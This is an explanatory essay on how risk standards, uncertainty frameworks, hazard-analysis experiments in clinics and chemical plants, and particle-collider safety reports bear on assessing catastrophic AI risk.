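# Choosing risk assessment methods and stakeholder input for catastrophic AI risk

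## What the risk standards advise when experience is limited

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with an activity, estimating how likely and how serious the harm would be, and deciding whether that is acceptable. Much of it relies on experience. An analyst of airline safety can count crashes per million flights, and an epidemiologist studying a familiar disease can count cases. Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility of very widespread harm, such as millions of deaths, the collapse of social order, or human extinction. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of that size, so assessors have no accident record from which to calculate a rate.

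Other fields have faced the same difficulty, and international standards bodies give general advice on it. Their two main documents are both voluntary guidance. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes how any organisation can manage risk. IEC 31010, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers techniques for assessing risk. In ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard*, Jean Cross, who led the experts responsible for IEC 31010, called it a complement to ISO 31000 because it sets out how to assess risk and where each technique is strong or weak. The current edition of IEC 31010, *Risk management — Risk assessment techniques* (2019), has a short passage on new and poorly understood dangers, and writers on AI risk have since taken it up.

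### The basic terms

ISO defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". An organisation wants something, does not know what will happen, and may end up better or worse off as a result. Safety engineers usually mean something narrower. Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a joint ISO and IEC guide under which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They themselves use the word for the possibility of an undesired event. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of mental tasks.)

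A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vial of dangerous virus in a freezer. The risk also depends on how likely the virus is to escape and how many people it would then infect. IEC defines likelihood broadly as the "chance of something happening", whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in words or numbers. A probability is a number between 0 and 1, so an assessor who writes "unlikely" has stated a likelihood but not a probability. ISO defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that can affect a decision, is affected by it, or expects to be. Stakeholders don't need expertise, so a virologist at a laboratory and a family living next to it both qualify.

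Risk assessment has three steps. In identification, assessors list the risks. In analysis, they study the causes, likelihood and consequences of each. In evaluation, they compare the results with the organisation's criteria and conclude whether each risk is acceptable or needs treatment. For a new AI model, assessors might identify the possibility that it helps someone make a pathogen. They would then analyse how much it helps, how many people would try, and how far an outbreak would spread. Finally, they would evaluate whether the developer can release the model with its current safeguards. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, especially whether it could cause harm, so despite their name they belong mostly to analysis. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use these tests alongside the older techniques.

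### Kinds of uncertainty

IEC distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, such as the throw of a fair die, and further research cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or better models can reduce it.

The difference between chance variation and missing knowledge affects the choice of method, according to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that began with about 370 publications. A method that represents one well may represent the other badly. Probability distributions and repeated random simulation suit chance variation, such as the spread in the lifetimes of a machine part. For missing knowledge, such as the unknown failure rate of a new technology, the review suggests scenarios, intervals in place of single values, and expert elicitation,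 a structured way of getting numerical judgements from experts and combining them.

IEC adds two kinds of uncertainty that more data would not resolve. Linguistic uncertainty comes from vague words. Two experts may give different odds of an AI system "escaping human control" because they picture different events. Decision uncertainty concerns professional judgement, company values and social norms. For example, testing an AI model cannot determine how to rank different kinds of harm. Koessler and Schuett write that a larger death toll is clearly worse than a smaller one, but that it is very hard to rank either against lasting environmental damage or the decay of public knowledge through misinformation.

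A missing accident record is mainly an epistemic problem, and research may resolve some of it. IEC accepts that some uncertainty may remain, and that assessors cannot always describe risk as a set of events, consequences and likelihoods. As a fallback, it suggests that organisations aware of their uncertainty set up early warnings and build the resilience to cope with surprises.

### What clause 5 says

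In clause 5 of the standard, IEC says the way to assess risk depends on how complex and novel the situation is and how much people know about it. The clause describes two extremes and the cases between them.

At one extreme, nothing about the situation is new or unusual, people understand the risk well, and the consequences for stakeholders are minor. Decisions are then likely to follow established rules, procedures and earlier assessments, as when a technician follows the manual to replace a pressure valve.

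Very novel, complex or challenging issues, with "high uncertainty and little experience", are at the other extreme. IEC gives the same treatment to cases where stakeholders' views differ strongly. Assessors have little information, and conventional analysis techniques might not be useful or meaningful. IEC suggests that multiple techniques "might be used to gain a partial understanding" of the risk. People then make judgements in the context of organisational and societal values and stakeholder views.

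IEC writes "might" here, which is weaker than "should", the word that ISO and IEC reserve for recommendations, and it offers only a partial understanding. It adds that its techniques have their greatest application between the two extremes, where complexity is moderate and some information exists. An assessor facing an unprecedented catastrophe may therefore combine several tools, but IEC expects those tools to work best in other situations. Someone still has to make a judgement about values, whatever the results.

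Koessler and Schuett give firmer advice, concluding that AGI companies "should use several techniques in a given situation", even where the techniques overlap. They cite the clause, and a study that applied two hazard analysis methods to one clinic, as recommending multiple techniques and a variety of stakeholder views. The change from "might" to "should" is their own, and they make it because each technique has its own focus. For example, scenario analysis works forward from present trends to possible futures, while the fishbone method works backward from an accident to its causes. They also say that the established techniques will not be sufficient for catastrophic AI risk.

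IEC offers no evidence in clause 5 that several techniques do better than one, but there are reasons to expect it. Techniques that approach a problem differently tend to miss different things, and conflicts between their results show how much the answer depends on assumptions. Adding techniques can fill the gaps specific to each, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. For example, if three techniques all draw on the same five experts, and those experts share a mistaken picture of the technology, three matching results are worth little more than one.

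### Why one figure may not be enough

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, has argued against reducing incomplete knowledge to a single estimate. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) starts with the two inputs to a conventional risk calculation, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and considers what happens when we lack confidence in either one.

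- **Risk**, in Stirling's strict sense, means that assessors can be confident about both. Ordinary probabilistic methods work here, for instance on road accidents or familiar diseases.
- **Uncertainty** means that they can describe the outcomes but have no definitive basis for a single set of probabilities. Stirling takes this sense from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes.
- **Ambiguity** means that people disagree about the outcomes themselves: what counts as harm, how to measure it, how to weigh one harm against another. Such disputes can persist even over events that have already happened.
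- **Ignorance** means that neither outcomes nor probabilities are clear. Before scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, the trouble was not a badly calculated probability. The mechanism itself came as a surprise, so there was nothing to put into a calculation.

Stirling calls the scheme a heuristic because in practice the four conditions usually occur together. Kutej and Rass classify them differently, treating ambiguity as one form of epistemic uncertainty but keeping ignorance separate because nobody in that position can state even a plausible range. IEC uses "uncertainty" for all of these.

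In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 comment in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a field with plenty of data. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. Yet equally authoritative, peer-reviewed results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study could have thought the answer much more certain than it was. The comparison does not prove that probabilities are useless, since a very wide range is also a quantitative finding, but it shows that a narrow range in a single study can result from that study's assumptions. A single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has far less data behind it than these studies had.

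As a remedy, Stirling proposes "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts lay out several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee already works somewhat like this, publishing its members' contrasting recommendations with their reasons. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues tried a version called multicriteria mapping on genetically modified crops. It uses scores and weights to show how the ranking of the options changes when people frame the question differently. Civil servants told Stirling that such results would be "absolutely no use" for policy, but the responsible cabinet minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Stirling's single anecdote about his own study is only weak evidence against the assumption that decision-makers will accept nothing but a single number.

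The philosopher Dominic Roser doubts that missing probabilities matter so much. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, and that decision rules should use even poorly founded ones if they are the best available. The line between risk and uncertainty then loses its practical importance. Roser still thinks precautionary intuitions should guide people, even when they have probabilities. His argument is strong against anyone who refuses to estimate at all, but it is weaker under ignorance, because reserving some probability for "something nobody has thought of" does little to help people decide what to prepare for.

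*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, has a separate category for uncertainties that assessors recognise as relevant but cannot include in their overall figure. This can happen because the question is too badly defined for any number to be right, or because the question is clear but assessors cannot judge from present evidence how large the effect is. Both are most likely in novel or complex problems. The same division applies to AI. An expert can give a probability, however shaky, that AI will kill a stated share of humanity by a stated year. Someone would have to define AI "going badly" before an expert could give a probability for that.

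### Whose views count, and for what

IEC gives more definite advice on stakeholders than on techniques. Under clause 6.1.3, assessors "should" identify stakeholders, along with anyone likely to have useful knowledge or relevant views, and consider their perspectives. IEC recommends this for every assessment, routine or not, even when those people don't take part, and treats their participation as optional.

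IEC lists eight things that involving stakeholders can achieve, half of which concern knowledge. Stakeholders can explain the context, bring different fields of expertise together, supply skill in particular techniques, and reveal gaps that need filling. Involving them also helps assessors understand what people care about, and it informs the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, particularly when the stakeholders would bear it. Finally, it can satisfy a duty to inform or consult, and it can win support for the results.

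These aims can call for different participants. An assessor who lacks knowledge will look for specialists. One who wants to know whether a risk is acceptable needs to involve the people exposed to it. For extinction risk that means everyone, and deliberation with members of the public is one way to approach that. An assessor who mainly wants support has a reason to invite people who already agree. IEC does not say which aim should take priority. Koessler and Schuett favour techniques that combine many viewpoints, and their examples are experts from different disciplines and employees in different positions. Such a group can improve the analysis considerably, but it has no special standing to decide what risk the rest of the world should accept.

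### The catalogue of techniques

Annex B of IEC 31010 contains 42 entries on risk assessment techniques, grouped into ten families. Koessler and Schuett used it as the starting point for their own selection. Most of the techniques began in engineering, but IEC expects users to adapt and combine them.

| Family | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting views | Drawing out what stakeholders and experts know or think | Delphi technique, interviews, surveys |
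| Identifying risk | Finding what could go wrong | Checklists, scenario analysis, hazard and operability studies |
| Sources, causes and drivers | Tracing why it could go wrong | Fishbone method |
| Controls | Checking whether safeguards would work | Bow tie analysis, layers of protection analysis |
| Consequences and likelihood | Estimating how bad and how probable an event is | Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks |
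| Dependencies and interactions | Seeing how one factor alters another | Causal mapping, cross-impact analysis |
| Measures of risk | Expressing a risk as a quantity | Value at risk, toxicological assessment |
| Significance | Judging how much a risk matters and whether it is tolerable | Frequency-number diagrams, risk indices |
| Choosing between options | Comparing courses of action | Cost-benefit analysis, multi-criteria analysis |
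| Recording and reporting | Keeping and communicating the results | Risk registers, risk matrices |

Clause 5 leaves open whether the "multiple techniques" should make the same contribution to a decision or different ones. A team might pair a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures, with an event tree, which follows the consequences of one failure forward. Both help to estimate consequences and likelihood. Or it might pair a Delphi panel, in which experts answer in rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own, with a bow tie diagram, which places the causes of an event on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards in between. The panel provides an estimate, and the diagram provides a check on the safeguards.

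### Guidance written for AI

ISO and IEC published a standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, in February 2023. A year later the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024). Its clauses follow the order of ISO 31000, with extra guidance where AI seems to call for it, and its annexes cover common objectives, sources of risk and the life cycle of an AI system. None of the annexes catalogues techniques, so an assessor choosing between methods still needs IEC 31010.

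Because AI can have far-reaching effects, it goes further on participation and advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, rather than only consider their perspectives in their absence. Organisations should use this dialogue to tell people about harms and benefits and to bring their feedback into the process. Using an AI system can also create stakeholders who had no previous connection with the organisation.

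The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST accepts quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods of measurement. It asks organisations to consider how they will track risks that current techniques cannot measure well, and to collect feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. Like IEC, NIST is open about method, but it puts more weight on tracking poorly measured risks over time. Koessler and Schuett found both AI documents relatively abstract and wanted further work on adapting them to AGI companies.

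### Objections to ISO 31000

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has criticised the foundations of this system for years. Aven and Aven (2011), in *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, challenged basing the concept of risk on meeting defined objectives. Aven (2011), in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, reviewed the vocabulary behind ISO 31000 and argued that it fails in several ways. Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, also criticised the scientific basis and consistency of such standards and how committees write them. They concluded that the current reliance on standards is a "serious threat" to the advancement of the risk and safety fields, and called for broader, more scientific arenas to guide practice.

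The objection about objectives is especially strong for catastrophes. ISO 31000 is about risks that organisations face. If a company's objectives are revenue, reputation and a launch date, then under the standard's definition of risk, the deaths of strangers count only as far as the company has chosen to care about them. Two developers with identical models and different objectives would record different risks. A company can make avoiding mass harm an objective, and consultation brings in outside interests, but the assessment then depends on a choice that management made before anyone applied a technique.

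The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of bodies that accredit certifiers, defends the shared vocabulary in *Standards and Accreditation* (2021), though it does not address Aven directly. The IAF credits the agreed terms with giving risk management rigour and notes that much of the business community uses ISO's definition. Wide use makes it easier for people to work together, but it does not make a concept sound. Much of IEC 31010 does not depend on this dispute, because a fault tree gives the same result whichever definition of risk the analyst prefers.

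Some practitioners share Aven's criticism of ISO 31000. New Zealand Security Magazine's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2023) reported on a white paper that traced the standard to models from the 1980s. According to ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines*, a third edition is now at the committee draft stage, and the comment period closed on 1 March 2026. The responsible ISO committee also has a working group on societal risk management, a subject much closer to catastrophic AI risk than the risks of running a single organisation.

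## Two hazard analysis methods applied to one clinic

Koessler and Schuett's advice that AI companies should use several techniques rests partly on a small experiment in the English health service. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) asked two groups of staff to look for hazards in the same clinic using two different methods, then compared the lists. The clinic had nothing to do with AI or catastrophes, but the experiment tests the standards' assumption that different techniques find different hazards.

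The service, in north central London, looks after people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients see a pharmacist every six to eight weeks for a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how quickly their blood clots. The pharmacist then sets the dose and the date of the next visit.

### How the two methods work

Both methods start from a map of the work. Potts and colleagues gave both groups the same map, which divided the process into seven steps, from obtaining the list of patients to concluding the appointment.

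The Structured What If Technique (SWIFT) is a disciplined form of brainstorming. At each step of a process, a facilitator asks what would happen if things departed from normal practice. The answers become a list of risks ranked by severity. At the clinic, the facilitator began with "What if the patient list was not obtained" and asked further questions to draw out the likely effects. The group then chose the three risks it thought most important, including a failure or delay in referring a patient to the service.

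Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA) is a medical version of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older engineering method. The group asks how each step could fail and what might cause the failure. It scores the likelihood and severity of each failure from 1 to 5, and a matrix converts the two scores into a colour. A rare failure with a moderate effect is yellow, and a likely failure with a catastrophic effect is red. For amber and red failures, the group uses a decision tree to decide whether to go on to causes, remedies and ways of measuring success. For example, the group rated recording an incorrect dose as red and decided to take it further.

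Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same two facilitators ran both sessions on one day. The SWIFT group met first, for two hours, and identified 61 risks. The HFMEA group met for six hours, including lunch, and identified 72, of which it marked 42 for further analysis.

### How far the lists agreed

| List | Risks | Full match in the other list | Partial match | No match |
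|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| HFMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other, even counting partial matches. The numbers of full matches differ by one because a single risk on one list sometimes covered two on the other. The groups also disagreed about which risks were serious. The HFMEA group wanted to pursue 12 red risks. None had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including the incorrect dose, had no match. Two of SWIFT's top three risks were on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA group had not rated them as high risks.

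The two groups agreed much more at some steps than at others. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched fully. For scheduling the appointment, the SWIFT group listed five risks and the HFMEA group listed 13, and none matched fully. This may be because a blood test can go wrong in fewer ways.

Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently, and their first verdicts had a kappa of 0.48, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion. Other raters would probably have reached somewhat different totals, but they are unlikely to have found matches for all of the 33 and 42 unmatched risks.

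### Estimating what neither group found

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks existed in total. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the pond, and later catch a second sample. If few of the second sample carry marks, the pond must hold many fish. In its simplest form:

estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ overlap

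If each partial match counts as half, the overlap is about 23 and the estimated total is 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or about 191 risks. Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected formula and got 190. The two groups found about 110 distinct risks between them, which leaves roughly 80 that neither found.

That estimate of missed risks rises to about 150 if only full matches count, and falls below 50 if partial matches count in full. The method also assumes that the population is fixed, that every member is equally easy to catch, and that the two catches are independent. Hazards meet none of these conditions. A group can split one hazard into several by describing it in more detail, so there is no fixed number to estimate. Some hazards are more obvious than others, which raises the overlap and makes the total look too small. The groups shared a map and facilitators, which has the same effect. But if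 the two methods led people to different kinds of hazard, the overlap would be too low and the estimate too high. The calculation supports the claim that both lists were incomplete, but not any particular count.

The clinic's earlier safety work provided better evidence of gaps. Incident investigations and researchers' observation of the service had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a central problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The choice and checking of the blood-testing machines, which the board overseeing the clinic had discussed at length, were also largely absent. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment, but the topic was "parked" because it didn't fit the structure. One item about understanding a new dose still reached the final list.

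Potts and colleagues blame the map for much of this. It covered only the work under the clinic's direct control, but according to the incident investigations and interviews, the most serious risks arose where patients pass between services. Two methods that start from the same map will both miss risks outside it. The choice of participants may also have mattered. Neither workshop included a patient or a family doctor, while the board had patient representatives.

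### Was it the method or the people?

The groups differed in membership and available time as well as method, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from the methods. Potts and colleagues accept that the participants may explain some of it, but reply that structured methods are meant to overcome such differences. That is a fair criticism of the methods, but it doesn't establish that using a second method is the best remedy.

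*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which two teams used the same method, FMEA, to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers recruited the teams in 2009 at two hospitals in one National Health Service trust. According to the summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), each team listed about 50 failures, and only 17 were common to both. The teams did not agree on the top five, and their risk scores totalled 1,165 and 4,518.

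Seventeen out of 50 is about a third, which is close to the overlap in the London clinic. There, with partial matches counted as half, SWIFT found 32% of HFMEA's risks and HFMEA found 37% of SWIFT's. So two teams using the same method agreed about as little as two teams using different methods. The comparison is rough because the experiments covered different processes and may have matched risks by different rules. Still, it gives an organisation good reason to think that a second team might add as many hazards to its list as a second method would. Settling the question would take several teams for each method, and the London clinic had only enough eligible staff for two groups of five.

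Two teams of professionals can also overlook the same failures. Shebl and colleagues checked the antibiotic lists against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had foreseen. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, a simple failure and the most commonly reported one.

Shebl and colleagues also object to the arithmetic of standard FMEA, which multiplies three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard the failure is to detect. These scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 does not mean twice as bad as a 4. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 in that order has a product of 192, as does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second to only 216. Ranking hazards by this product can therefore produce priorities that reflect the scale more than the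 danger.

### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

Chemical engineering analysts have far more data and training than the clinic's staff had. From 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, coordinated an exercise in which 11 teams analysed the same installation. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the installation had a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne tank of refrigerated ammonia, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the teams' final results showed "very large differences", and that the sources of these differences could not be traced in enough detail from the exercise.

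A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those sources. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed another ammonia store of much the same design. The teams chose their own methods for finding hazards, including SWIFT, checklists drawn from past accidents, and diagrams that work back from an accident to its causes. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. This is a better result than the clinic's, probably in large part because people have long experience of storing ammonia and recording the accidents.

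The numbers agreed much less well. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ran from 2 in 100 million per year to 4 in 10,000 per year, a 20,000-fold range. Much of the gap arose because the teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres, and different hours of use. Once all of them used the same length and hours, the highest estimate was only about six times the lowest.

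Common assumptions did not always narrow the ranges this much. After the recalculation, seven of the 11 ranges were within a factor of 100, but the range for a broken connection between a tanker truck and its unloading arm was still 14,000-fold. This was because one team had split the accident into four causes, such as the truck moving unintentionally, and published failure rates existed for only one of them. The team guessed the other three rates, and those guesses made up most of its total.

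Teams also interpreted the wording of the scenario differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that part of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario five stars for importance, the highest rating among the sources of uncertainty.

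The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, and all ranked the rupture of a truck's tank least likely. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of estimating probabilities, could reach a completely different ranking. The ranking may therefore be more trustworthy than the numbers, at least among analysts who think about risk in the same way. But a planner deciding where to allow houses needs the numbers. For one tank rupture, one team calculated that deaths were possible up to 570 metres away, while another calculated 3,800 metres.

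### How often analysts combine methods

Few analysts follow the advice to use several methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, of which 49 used one technique and 12 used two. Most of those 12 combined FMEA with a fault tree. Only six of the 62 used system-theoretic process analysis, which identifies unsafe control actions rather than failing steps. The reviewers had hoped to compare results across studies, but the studies overlapped too little. Physicists took part in 92% of the studies, and in eight they were the only professional group from the radiotherapy department.

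One likely reason is the time required. Westgard cites an estimate that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people meeting eight times. Nine of the ten participants in the London workshops already thought they had needed more time.

In surgery, combinations are more common. Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019) found them in 11 of the 20 studies reviewed in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, and every study that used a version of HFMEA also included direct observation of the work. In one reviewed study, safety observers recorded 65 irregularities per 100 cases over 211 operations. Staff reported seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 through the electronic system. Adding a new source of information can reveal more than holding another meeting of people who rely on their memories.

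### How far this applies to AI

The clinic comparison gives AI companies a sound reason not to treat the list of hazards from one workshop as complete. Structured discussion works in much the same way whatever the subject, and there is no obvious reason to expect five engineers discussing a new model to miss less than five people discussing a blood test. The engineers may well miss more, because they have less experience to draw on.

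An AI company that maps only its own training and release process will tend to overlook what happens when users connect its model to other systems, or when someone steals it. Separate teams should draw their own maps before they compare hazard lists, and at least one team should include people from outside the company.

The case for using several *methods*, as opposed to several teams or sources of information, is weaker than the citation to AI companies implies. None of these studies measured whether a longer list led to less harm. They also dealt mostly with failures that people understand, and in both medical experiments the researchers could compare the lists with years of incidents, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. A team could still check its list against AI companies' records of smaller failures, as Shebl and colleagues did with the missed doses.

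The ammonia exercises give more reason for caution about probabilities. Teams with published failure rates and a real plant to visit still produced estimates that differed by factors of hundreds or thousands for some accidents. They closed part of the gap by agreeing on measurable facts, such as the length of a pipe. Estimates of AI risk depend on quantities that nobody can measure that way, such as how many people would try to make a pathogen with a model's help. Analysts could bring their results closer together by agreeing on a figure, but if the figure was wrong, the results would be no more accurate.

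## Particle collider safety reports and the chance of a flawed argument

Physicists assessing whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth had no past accidents to study, unlike the analysts of the ammonia plants, who could look up how often pipes had broken. The physicists relied on theory and astronomy, and some of the probabilities they produced were extremely small. Their reports started a useful debate about how far to trust such numbers.

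A collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. Two colliders caused concern. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, was about to start colliding gold nuclei in 1999. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the CERN laboratory near Geneva started up in 2008 and collides protons and, in separate runs, lead nuclei.

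### The Brookhaven reports

In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Johnson (2009) traces the RHIC controversy to a 1999 letter to *Scientific American* from a reader named Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that the machine might make "strangelets". Journalists began asking about those, and Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

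*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three dangers. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the Earth into strange matter.

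The physicists argued against the second danger using evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with matter and with each other. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have already happened in the region of space from which a disaster could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If such collisions could destroy space, one would almost certainly have done so already.

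The risk from strangelets took more work to assess. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collider could make them, and their stable form were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, and compared making a strangelet in a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. Even a generous calculation gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would produce one typical dangerous strangelet.

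The Moon also provides evidence of safety. It has no atmosphere, and cosmic rays have hit it directly for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up in the lunar soil, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. The limit on the risk therefore depends on what one assumes. If iron nuclei at lower energies are comparable to gold nuclei at RHIC, the Moon's survival limits the risk over ten years to 2 in 100 billion. If only iron nuclei at RHIC energies are comparable, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If the comparison requires gold nuclei at RHIC energies, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

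Three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, avoided this problem by considering collisions in open space. Strangelets made there would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few such explosions for that to happen often. This gave a limit of 2 in 100 million. The limit does not hold if strangelets last long enough to start growing inside the Earth but decay before a star can form. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone could not give a fully satisfactory limit, and relied on theory.

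### What the limits meant

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) objected to how these limits had been presented to the public. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the physicists who wrote it removed the reassurance and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

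Kent multiplied the CERN theorists' limit by a world population of six billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is the ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, though De Rújula called it "absurd". Kent stressed that 120 is only an upper limit. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero. But anyone who relies on the upper limit alone has to be willing to accept 120 expected deaths.

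Kent used as a benchmark the British rules for nuclear waste, which are meant to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applied consistently to the whole population, that standard would require the yearly risk of destroying the Earth to be well below 1 in 10¹⁵, even with no value placed on future generations. None of the limits on the risk derived from astronomy came close to that.

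### CERN and black holes

In 1999 physicists also gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the safety argument then developed. A CERN group reported in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but no experiment had directly detected. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

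The result was a long paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano and a summary report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on Earth without destroying it. But as with strangelets, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet. The two works therefore present three successive arguments.

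1. Black holes this small should decay almost immediately, by Hawking radiation and because whatever particles can form, they should be able to turn back into.
2. If the black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived.
3. If they were stable and neutral, very dense stars would still have stopped them. Fast-growing black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before the ages that astronomers observe. Slow-growing ones would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

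Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The summary report strengthened this to "no conceivable danger" and, as Johnson points out, a CERN committee then described the summary as "proof" of safety, although the evidence had not changed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used the collider reports to make a general point about small probabilities. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it, a report can give the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

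P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it has a serious flaw. The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, so the reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely disaster is if it isn't.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid enough that a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes that, so the total risk is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the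 calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the estimated chance of disaster. Suppose the second argument is as likely to be flawed as the first, and that the chance of disaster is one in a billion if at least one argument is sound and, as before, one in a thousand if both are flawed.

| Arguments for safety | Chance that all are flawed | Total chance of disaster |
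|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two, where the second is flawed one time in ten when the first is | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

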